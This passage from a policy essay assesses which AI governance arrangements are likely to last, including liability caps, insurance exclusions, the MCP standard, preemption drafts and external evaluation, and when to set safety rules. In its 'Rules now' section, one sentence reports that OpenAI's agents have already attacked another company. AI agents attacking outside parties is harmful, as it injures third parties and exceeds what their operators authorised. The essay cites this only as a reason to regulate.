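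The best argument for this is speed. Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and laws defining a "frontier model" by its training go out of date as training methods change. Private bodies could revise their standards often and would check the whole company, not just one model. A developer would also know in advance what care it had to take, instead of learning it from a jury years later.

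But certifiers that compete for developers' business have a reason to be lenient. Ball anticipates this "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it, and the government's power to withdraw a licence would help if officials were willing to use it. The other objection is that victims may go uncompensated. If a criminal used a certified model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the criminal, who probably couldn't pay, but not the developer, even if the developer had ignored an obvious weakness that its certifier missed. The safe harbour would not affect the wholesaler's claim, since nobody misused the scheduling agent.

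CSIS also wants governments to license independent verifiers, but mainly to help insurers tell which customers are safe. Developers and their customers would then have a reason to seek certification, because it would make their insurance cheaper, and victims would keep their rights. That looks like the better arrangement, provided insurers are willing to sell the coverage.

### A nuclear-style cap

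Another proposal would copy the nuclear industry's scheme, which combines compulsory insurance, a shared pool and a limit on total liability. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered federal backstop on this model for catastrophic AI losses, to be introduced in stages. Its best argument is that disaster victims need money more than a winning claim against a bankrupt company. Compulsory cover would also give insurers a reason to inspect developers.

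The parallel with nuclear power is weak in three ways. Electricity companies refused to run reactors without protection from liability, whereas Anthropic had raised $32 billion from investors by October 2025, Semafor reports, with no cap on what it might owe third parties. The nuclear pool also draws on the owners of 95 reactors, most of whom could still pay after an accident at someone else's reactor. A pool of frontier developers would have a handful of members, and a single failure in a widely used model could cause losses across thousands of businesses at once. Finally, the United States requires a federal licence to run a reactor but has no such licence for frontier models to make up for weaker lawsuits.

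Congress could require insurance without capping liability. A developer would have to show that it could pay for a moderately large accident, and it would still be liable for any damage beyond that amount. Insurers might not be able to offer enough coverage at first, so the required amount would have to start low and rise. This would keep most of the benefit of the nuclear scheme but leave out the liability cap, which is the part that is hardest to remove later.

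### Federal preemption

Congress can also override, or preempt, state law. By June 2025 the House had passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. An attempt to add a similar rule to a defence bill also failed. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a third version, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

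For three years, the draft would block state laws on how companies develop AI models, but not laws on how people use them. In return, developers with annual revenue above $500 million would undergo outside audits twice a year. Supporters can argue that a model is the same product in every state, that fifty sets of development rules would be wasteful, and that the audits would exceed what any state now requires. The three-year limit makes this version much milder than the ten-year ban.

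Labour unions, consumer groups and a House Democratic commission rejected the draft within hours. In the United States, state legislatures have made voluntary safety promises binding, and the draft would replace California's and New York's frontier safety laws with a federal version. A law meant to be temporary may also last, as the nuclear liability Act did.

The draft's effect on compensation is less clear. Negligence law is mostly state law, but it applies to everyone, while the draft targets laws written specifically for AI development. If the draft passed in this form, developers might still argue that a verdict against how they trained a model amounts to a state rule on development. Congress could prevent that dispute by adding one sentence that preserves ordinary claims for harm.

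When the draft appeared, its sponsors were inviting comments before introducing it formally. By late September, Congress was deadlocked over AI legislation. The certification and nuclear-style schemes would also each need legislation.

### The four tests

Contract terms do best on reach and imitation. Competing companies use similar caps and copyright indemnities, and the cap can leave a loss with someone who never saw it, such as the wholesaler. The indemnities have lasted about three years, but developers can rewrite their terms at short notice. A single developer would find it expensive to drop the cap, because it would take on its customers' risks while its rivals did not. Courts could weaken the arrangement without changing the contracts by letting injured outsiders sue developers directly.

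The Character.AI settlement fails the tests as an agreement. Its terms are secret, so no one can copy them or write them into law, and it binds only the parties. It affects other people by preventing an appeals court from ruling in that case, and a ruling for or against OpenAI would largely erase that effect.

The standard AI exclusions in insurance policies are less than a year old, but many state regulators have already approved them, and insurers can add them when a policy renews without the customer having much say. Jones Day (2026) notes that the industry relies heavily on these standard forms, which helps them spread. An insurer can drop an exclusion as easily as it added one, but it may not know what to charge for the cover, because it collects no data on the losses it excludes. Cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature, and CSIS wants regulators to step in before the AI exclusions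 become entrenched in a second generation of forms.

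## Which AI agreements are likely to last, and when to set safety rules

Most AI agreements are new enough that they can still be changed. For example, insurers could drop their AI exclusions at the next renewal. Some agreements will probably become much harder to change within a few years. The older cases offer evidence about which ones, but it is weaker than it looks because historians mostly write about agreements that lasted.

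### The cases side by side

The table shows how each agreement does on the four tests, with older agreements first. "Partly" means an agreement passes a test only in some places or for some of the people it affects.

| Agreement | Outlived its term or first parties | Shapes outsiders' conduct | Taken up in law or later contracts | Costly to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-cent song royalty, 1909 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
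| Regulated Bell monopoly, 1921 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear liability cap, 1957 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ASCAP and BMI decrees, 1941 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Montreal Agreement on air travel, 1966 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| YouTube's Content ID, 2007 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| AT&T decree, 1956 | Yes | Yes | No | Doesn't apply |
| Digital recorder deal, 1989 | No | Partly | Yes | No |
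| Aeolian's contracts, 1902 | No | No | No | No |
| Kingsbury Commitment, 1913 | No | No | No | No |
| Google Books settlement, 2008 | No | No | No | No |
| White House AI commitments, 2023 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI safety frameworks, 2024 | Too early | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Liability caps in AI developers' terms | Too early | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| "Any lawful use" clause, 2026 | Too early | Yes | Partly | Partly |
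| AI exclusions in insurance, 2026 | Too early | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Licences for AI training data | Too early | Yes | Disputed | Partly |
| States' conditions for OpenAI, 2025 | Too early | Yes | No | Partly |
| Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| White House accord, 2026 | Too early | No | No | No |
| Embedded evaluators, 2026 | Too early | No | No | No |
| Bartz settlement, 2025 | Too early | No | No | No |
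| Anthropic's limits on military use | No | No | No | No |
| Character.AI settlement, 2026 | No | No | No | No |

Of the eleven older agreements, three pass all four tests, three more come close, and four pass at most one. No AI arrangement passes all four, mainly because most are too recent to pass the first.

### What the lasting agreements share

The six most durable agreements are the song royalty, the music decrees, the Bell monopoly, the nuclear cap, the Montreal Agreement and Content ID. In each case, a group that saved or earned money under the existing terms was better organised than the people who would have gained from a change. For example, record companies could lobby Congress more effectively than songwriters, and airline passengers had no say over the Montreal Agreement's $75,000 limit.

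Official adoption was nearly as common. Congress, a court or a regulator gave legal force to five of the six. The exception is Content ID, because American law doesn't require anything similar, though European law does.

Heavy investment mattered only in some cases. Bell's network and the nuclear plants cost billions of dollars, but a record company could have paid three cents a song without rebuilding anything. Expiry dates mattered even less. The nuclear cap was set to expire after ten years but will now run until 2065, while the Kingsbury letter had no end date but lost its force in under eight years.

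Agreements that failed had some of these features too. Aeolian and Google were large, well-organised companies with a lot to gain from their terms, but each needed a court's help and didn't get it. YouTube, by contrast, could start Content ID without anyone's permission. Official adoption doesn't guarantee that an agreement will last either. The digital recorder deal became law but faded along with the one kind of machine it covered.

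An AI agreement therefore looks more likely to last if an organised group depends on it and its wording will still fit the next generation of models. It also helps if nobody with the power to block it has a reason to.

### The agreements nobody remembers

These cases are a biased sample, because an agreement that lapsed quietly seldom gets a book or a lawsuit. Suppose that companies in young industries sign 1,000 agreements, and 50 become general rules. All 50 have an organised group that depends on them, but so do 300 of the 950 that lapse. Somebody who studies only the 50 will find such a group every time and may think it decisive. In fact, an agreement that has one becomes a general rule in only

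50 ÷ (50 + 300) ≈ 14 per cent

of cases. That is well above the average of 5 per cent for all agreements, but most of them still lapse.

A better sample would list every agreement of one kind before anyone knew how each turned out. American antitrust decrees come fairly close. When the Justice Department began to review its old decrees in 2018, almost 1,300 were still in force, because until 1979 it usually wrote them without an end date. Newer ones normally expire after ten years. The ASCAP and BMI decrees are among the 1,300, but few of the others set terms for a whole industry, and some bound companies that no longer existed. A decree without an end date tends to stay legally in force, but that is weak evidence that it will matter.

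The eight promises that AI companies made at the White House in July 2023 are a smaller complete list. At least three of them (assessing dangers before release, using outside testers and protecting model weights) now appear in some form in the laws of California and New York and in the European code. Three out of eight in about two years is a high rate. But the companies chose promises they thought they could keep, and legislators were already looking for AI rules to write, so the rate for ordinary contracts is probably much lower.

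A third approach is to choose cases with different outcomes. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, compared ad blockers, recommendation systems, automated financial advisers and spam filters. In the early years of email spam, volunteers kept public lists of abusive senders, and anyone could argue about who belonged on them. Large email companies later replaced the lists with software trained on private data. Filtering improved, but senders mostly lost the ability to find out why a message had disappeared or to challenge the decision.

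Ad blocking turned out differently because users could switch browsers. Volunteers maintain a public list of advertisements to block. In 2019 Google announced a redesign of Chrome that limits how many blocking rules an add-on can use, but Firefox kept the older design, and the full list still works there. Gamba and colleagues conclude that people can keep challenging a standard only if they can see how it works, have a formal way to object and control some of the technology it runs on. Their four cases are also too few to prove much, but the third condition fits the music industry, where radio stations could refuse ASCAP's price in 1941 because they had set up BMI.

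### How fast a default can settle

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a free standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, which an AI agent needs to search a company's files or change a booking. Without a standard, connecting ten applications to 200 tools could take 10 × 200 = 2,000 separate connections. MCP reduces this to 10 + 200 = 210 pieces of software, one for each application and each tool.

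Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other large developers adopted it within months, and according to Gamba and colleagues, MCP became the usual standard within a year of its release. Anthropic then gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which had 305 member organisations by October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

Monthly downloads of the software kits for building with MCP rose from over 90 million in November 2025 to over 700 million a year later (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, *Two Years of MCP Builders*, 2026). By August 2026, ChatGPT users' agents were calling MCP tools at 98 times the January rate (Agentic AI Foundation, *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless*, 2026). Downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems fetch the same software repeatedly, but nearly eightfold growth in a year is too large to explain that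 way.

The institutions around MCP also formed unusually early. MCP had a foundation and governing board about a year after its release. By comparison, the volunteers' ad-blocking list ran for five years before a company began charging advertisers to get past its blocker, and the public lists of spammers ran for eight years before the large email companies had their own forum. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, hold the board seats that control the foundation's budget and membership rules. Anyone can propose a change to the protocol and read the discussion, but organisations representing users have no formal standing.

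This matters for safety because the protocol and its default settings affect what an agent can do and what permission it needs. Gamba and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act never uses the term "agentic systems", and that European technical standards for agents are not due until 2027. By then, regulators will be writing rules for software that companies have already built around MCP.

MCP is weaker evidence about safety terms, however, because it is free and becomes more useful to each company as others adopt it, whereas an audit costs money and mostly benefits people outside the company. Burdensome defaults therefore need a law to spread, even though a convenient one can spread in a year.

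MCP has also kept changing since it became the default. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) describes a redesign planned for July 2026. Previously, an application and a tool had to open a session and both keep track of it. In the new version, each request carries everything needed to answer it, so any available server can respond. The redesign also adds a rule that a feature must stay available for at least twelve months after the maintainers announce its removal. A company that dislikes part of MCP can now plan around changes, but it has more to gain from persuading the maintainers than from leaving.

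### Which AI arrangements are likely to last

The ranking below is a judgement about which arrangements will still set terms in 2036 for people who never agreed to them, not about which ones should. The top and bottom of the ranking are more certain than the middle, where neighbouring entries could easily change places.

| Rank | Arrangement | Main reason for its place | What would change the ranking |
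|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Published safety frameworks | California, New York and the EU require them | Congress overrides the state laws without an equivalent |
| 2 | Liability caps in developers' terms | A developer that dropped its cap alone would take on costs its rivals avoid | Courts regularly make developers pay injured outsiders in full |
| 3 | MCP | Rival developers and toolmakers have all built on it | A large developer moves its agents to a protocol of its own |
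| 4 | Outside evaluation of developers | Europe usually requires it, and the White House now wants it | A company ignores the White House's deadline and nothing happens |
| 5 | Licences for music and current news | Developers buy access that fair use cannot give them | Developers let the first contracts lapse |
| 6 | AI exclusions in insurance | Insurers share standard forms and lack data on losses | Insurers start covering AI in ordinary policies |
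| 7 | "Any lawful use" in military contracts | Officials have orders to copy it | Congress sets its own limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons |
| 8 | States' conditions for OpenAI | One company's charity status gave the states their power | The nonprofit keeps its special shares through a stock market listing |
| 9 | A general duty to pay for training text | Courts disagree, and two of the main rulings reject it | An appeals court in California or New York counts lost training fees |
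| 10 | The September accord and the 30-day review | Companies can leave without a penalty | Congress or a regulator adopts the terms |
| 11 | Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models | It ends in 2032 | The companies extend it |
| 12 | The Bartz and Character.AI settlements | They resolve past claims and leave nothing to renew | Courts treat the $3,000 price as a benchmark |

Outside evaluation has the most uncertain position. A month ago it would have ranked lower, because it depended entirely on agreements that the companies could end. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It isn't clear what would happen to a company that missed the deadline, but having one makes it much easier to tell who has complied.

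The accord is much less likely to last than the evaluators it called for. But its signatories will meet regularly to work on common standards, according to 央广网 (2026), the website of China National Radio, and those meetings could still produce an organisation with a stake in the terms. Legislators could then adopt the standards even if everyone had forgotten the accord, as happened to the 2023 promises.

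Training data appears twice because developers must keep buying access to new articles and music but have less reason to keep paying for text they already hold, unless a court requires it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

If some of these arrangements will be hard to change in ten years, there is a clear case for setting public rules before then, but it is difficult to know what the rules should be. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that while a technology is young and easy to control, nobody knows enough about its effects to say which controls it needs, and by the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the 1900s thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

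Collingridge thought that decision-makers should prefer options that are easy to correct and actively look for signs that they have made a mistake, rather than try harder to predict the future. So how easily a decision can be corrected matters as much as when it is made.

### Rules now

People who want binding rules soon think that the first half of the dilemma has largely passed. OpenAI's agents have already attacked another company, and the promises meant to prevent another attack carry no penalties. While rules are delayed, private contracts and technical defaults settle the question. Gamba and colleagues say now is a critical moment to give users formal standing in decisions about MCP, before its design choices become habits.

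Members of Congress now have three serious bills on frontier AI, according to Hashim and colleagues. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest by requiring developers to get approval before every release of an advanced model. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, a striking change from the preemption draft of June 2026. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored that draft, is now behind one of the three bills.

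These bills may not pass, since Trump opposes new federal legislation. They would also have to work for models that nobody has built yet.

### Rules later

Lemley and Noti-Victor argue for patience. They think very early rules are often counterproductive because legislators respond to recent, prominent failures. A few serious driverless car crashes, for example, are little evidence of whether the cars are safer than human drivers overall. Lemley and Noti-Victor do accept that some products, such as vaping devices marketed to teenagers, need urgent action, and that a technology may become harder to regulate once interest groups have formed around it.

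Their examples are laws that became outdated as technology changed. In 1984 Congress created a new kind of intellectual property to protect the patterns that manufacturers used to make computer chips, but owners used the right only twice because manufacturing methods changed. Utah intended its 1995 law on digital signatures as a model for other states, but it and similar laws of the 1990s soon became obsolete because legislators had not anticipated how people would behave online. Lemley and Noti-Victor also warn that compliance costs fall hardest on start-ups.

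Ball adds an example from AI. Several laws and proposals identified dangerous models by the amount of computing used to train them. Developers then began to improve models through further training after the main stage, and some clearly frontier models fell below the thresholds. Ball also thinks no one can predict the right system for the period after advanced AI arrives, partly because AI will change what governments can do.

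An early rule can also grow. Ball reports that US export controls on AI chips began as a narrow restriction on China. Chips kept reaching China by other routes, so within about two years officials had moved to regulating the worldwide spread of advanced chips and models. Ball thinks the controls may still have been wise, but each step made the next one harder to avoid.

The list of obsolete laws also has a selection problem, because nobody collects early laws that worked unremarkably. The obsolete laws also did limited damage. A chip right that owners used only twice did far less harm than the two-cent royalty, which stayed in force for 68 years.

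### Private agreements as experiments

Supporters of a third approach, which includes Ball's plan for competing private certifiers, see private agreements as a way to learn what works without imposing one answer on everyone. A method that fails affects only the companies that chose it, and if one works, legislators can adopt it. Safety frameworks followed roughly this path.

Private agreements are useful as experiments only if outsiders can see the results, and often they can't. Outsiders cannot read most training licences or the government's 30-day review framework. Embedding evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI is a better experiment, because the evaluators can publish their findings and the two companies' terms differ. But both companies chose who would assess them and can redact the findings. If both arrangements run smoothly, the reason may be that outside evaluation works or that the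 companies avoided assessors who would have caused trouble.

Experiments also need a way to end, because a company that has built its business on one version will defend that version even if another worked better.

### What rapid progress changes

Suppose that a safety rule adopted today has a 50 per cent chance of being badly designed, and that correcting it would cost $10 billion because companies would have adapted to it. The expected cost of acting now is $5 billion. Waiting three years would cut the chance of a bad design to 20 per cent, but accidents in the meantime would cost $2 billion. The total is then

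$2 billion + 0.2 × $10 billion = $4 billion,

so waiting is better. If the rule were easy to revise, and a correction cost only $2 billion, acting now would cost 0.5 × $2 billion = $1 billion. Waiting would cost $2 billion + 0.2 × $2 billion = $2.4 billion. Acting now would be better, even though the chance of a mistake is the same.

Faster AI progress makes waiting more dangerous, but it also makes a rule written today more likely to be wrong. If accidents over the three years cost $4 billion, waiting would cost $6 billion in total, and even the rigid rule would be worth adopting today. But if the chance of a bad design were 90 per cent, the rigid rule would cost $9 billion, and waiting would be better again. An easily revised rule would be the best choice in both cases, costing $1 billion in the first and $1.8 billion in the second.

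AI progress is also much faster than legislation. Ball estimated in 2025 that an expensive AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. If a bill takes two years to pass, a capability that cost $100 million when the bill was drafted may cost about $1 million when the law takes effect. By then, a rule aimed at a few large companies could apply to hundreds of small ones.

This suggests that legislators can decide soon who may inspect a developer, which incidents it must report and who can stop a release, because those powers will be useful however the technology develops. Training thresholds, fees and liability limits depend on facts that change every year, so somebody other than Congress should be able to revise them. Britain's song royalty, which a government department could raise, worked much better over time than the American one.

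Even these early powers could protect large developers from competition. State telephone commissions kept out the company that wanted to serve New Washington, Ohio, at lower prices, and a regulator that must approve each new model could have the same effect. Lemley and Noti-Victor suggest exempting small companies from certain rules for a limited time, and they are most suspicious of rules that restrict entry to a market. A power to inspect developers and stop dangerous releases carries less of this risk than requiring every developer to get a licence before it starts.

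### Keeping an agreement open to revision

Several legal tools can make a rule or private agreement cheaper to correct. None of them works reliably on its own.

**Expiry dates** force somebody to reconsider the rules. Congress used two renewals of the nuclear cap to make reactor operators bear more of the cost of accidents, but by 2024 the industry depended on the Act and got a 40-year extension with few changes. The June draft on state AI laws, which Kelley (2026) describes in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, would have had the same problem, because developers would have spent the three years preparing to ask for an extension. Expiry is more useful if the beneficiaries like the terms that apply afterwards less, since they then have to offer something to keep the old ones.

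**Publication** lets outsiders see which terms are spreading. Drug companies sometimes pay a competitor to stop challenging a patent and delay a cheaper version of the drug. They must send these settlements to the Federal Trade Commission, and Lemley and Noti-Victor say this requirement has reduced the number of anticompetitive payments. A similar rule for AI training licences could reveal whether a price covers training or only access to new articles. But publication may not be enough to change a term. For example, songwriters couldn't raise the two-cent royalty even though everyone in the music business knew the rate.

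**Court review of effects on outsiders** stopped the Google Books settlement. Courts already have to consider absent owners in class actions and the public interest in antitrust decrees. Lemley and Noti-Victor would extend this review to other settlements between competitors and to disputes over copyrights and patents, and would give outsiders a chance to comment. Judges may not be able to do much with this power. In 1995, one refused to approve an antitrust decree against Microsoft because it left out important competition problems, and an appeals court overruled him. Most training licences would also go unreviewed because the parties never sued each other.

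**Rules that settlements set no precedent** would weaken licensing feedback. Music streaming shows the need for them. For almost a decade, the established services paid a royalty for copying songs as well as one for performing them, although the law arguably didn't require both. Lemley and Noti-Victor report that by 2018 Congress could make the payment compulsory without controversy. The judges who set music royalties now examine such deals much more sceptically before using them as a guide to price. Even if judges ignore a private price, negotiators who have seen it will still start from it.

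Settlements also affect the law by preventing rulings. Lemley and Noti-Victor want courts to refuse to erase past decisions at the request of settling parties. Some state courts go further and decide an important question even after the parties have settled, as California's Supreme Court did in 2002. Federal courts generally can't, because the Constitution limits them to live disputes. The state courts' approach would not have helped in the Character.AI case, which was in federal court and settled long before an appeal.

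**Legal defaults** apply when the parties fail to agree. If a radio station rejects ASCAP's price, a court sets a reasonable fee, so neither side can win by refusing to deal. The default has to be fair because it also shapes every deal the parties negotiate themselves, as the two-cent royalty did. For AI, a law could let companies choose their evaluators and negotiate access with them, but have a regulator appoint one if they had not agreed within, say, 60 days. Companies would then gain less from delay, and an evaluator could refuse bad terms.

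**Lower switching costs** help customers who have already signed. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI supplier and a business customer that finds it expensive to switch. A customer that can't credibly leave gains little from finding faults, so it checks less, and the supplier then spends less on preventing harm. In the paper's numerical example, the chance of harm is 60 per cent if the supplier takes no precautions. With high switching costs and no independent audit, the supplier cuts it to 37 per cent. Low switching costs bring it down to 27 per cent, and adding an independent audit brings it to zero. The numbers are illustrative rather than estimated, but they reflect the model's general result that a strong enough audit works however locked in the customer is.

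A company can have the legal right to leave an agreement and still find it expensive to switch. OpenAI has been free since April 2026 to sell its products through any cloud company, but it still faces the cost of moving its models to different chips. A shared standard can reduce switching costs. For example, a business that has connected its files and software through MCP can keep most of those connections when it changes to another developer's model.
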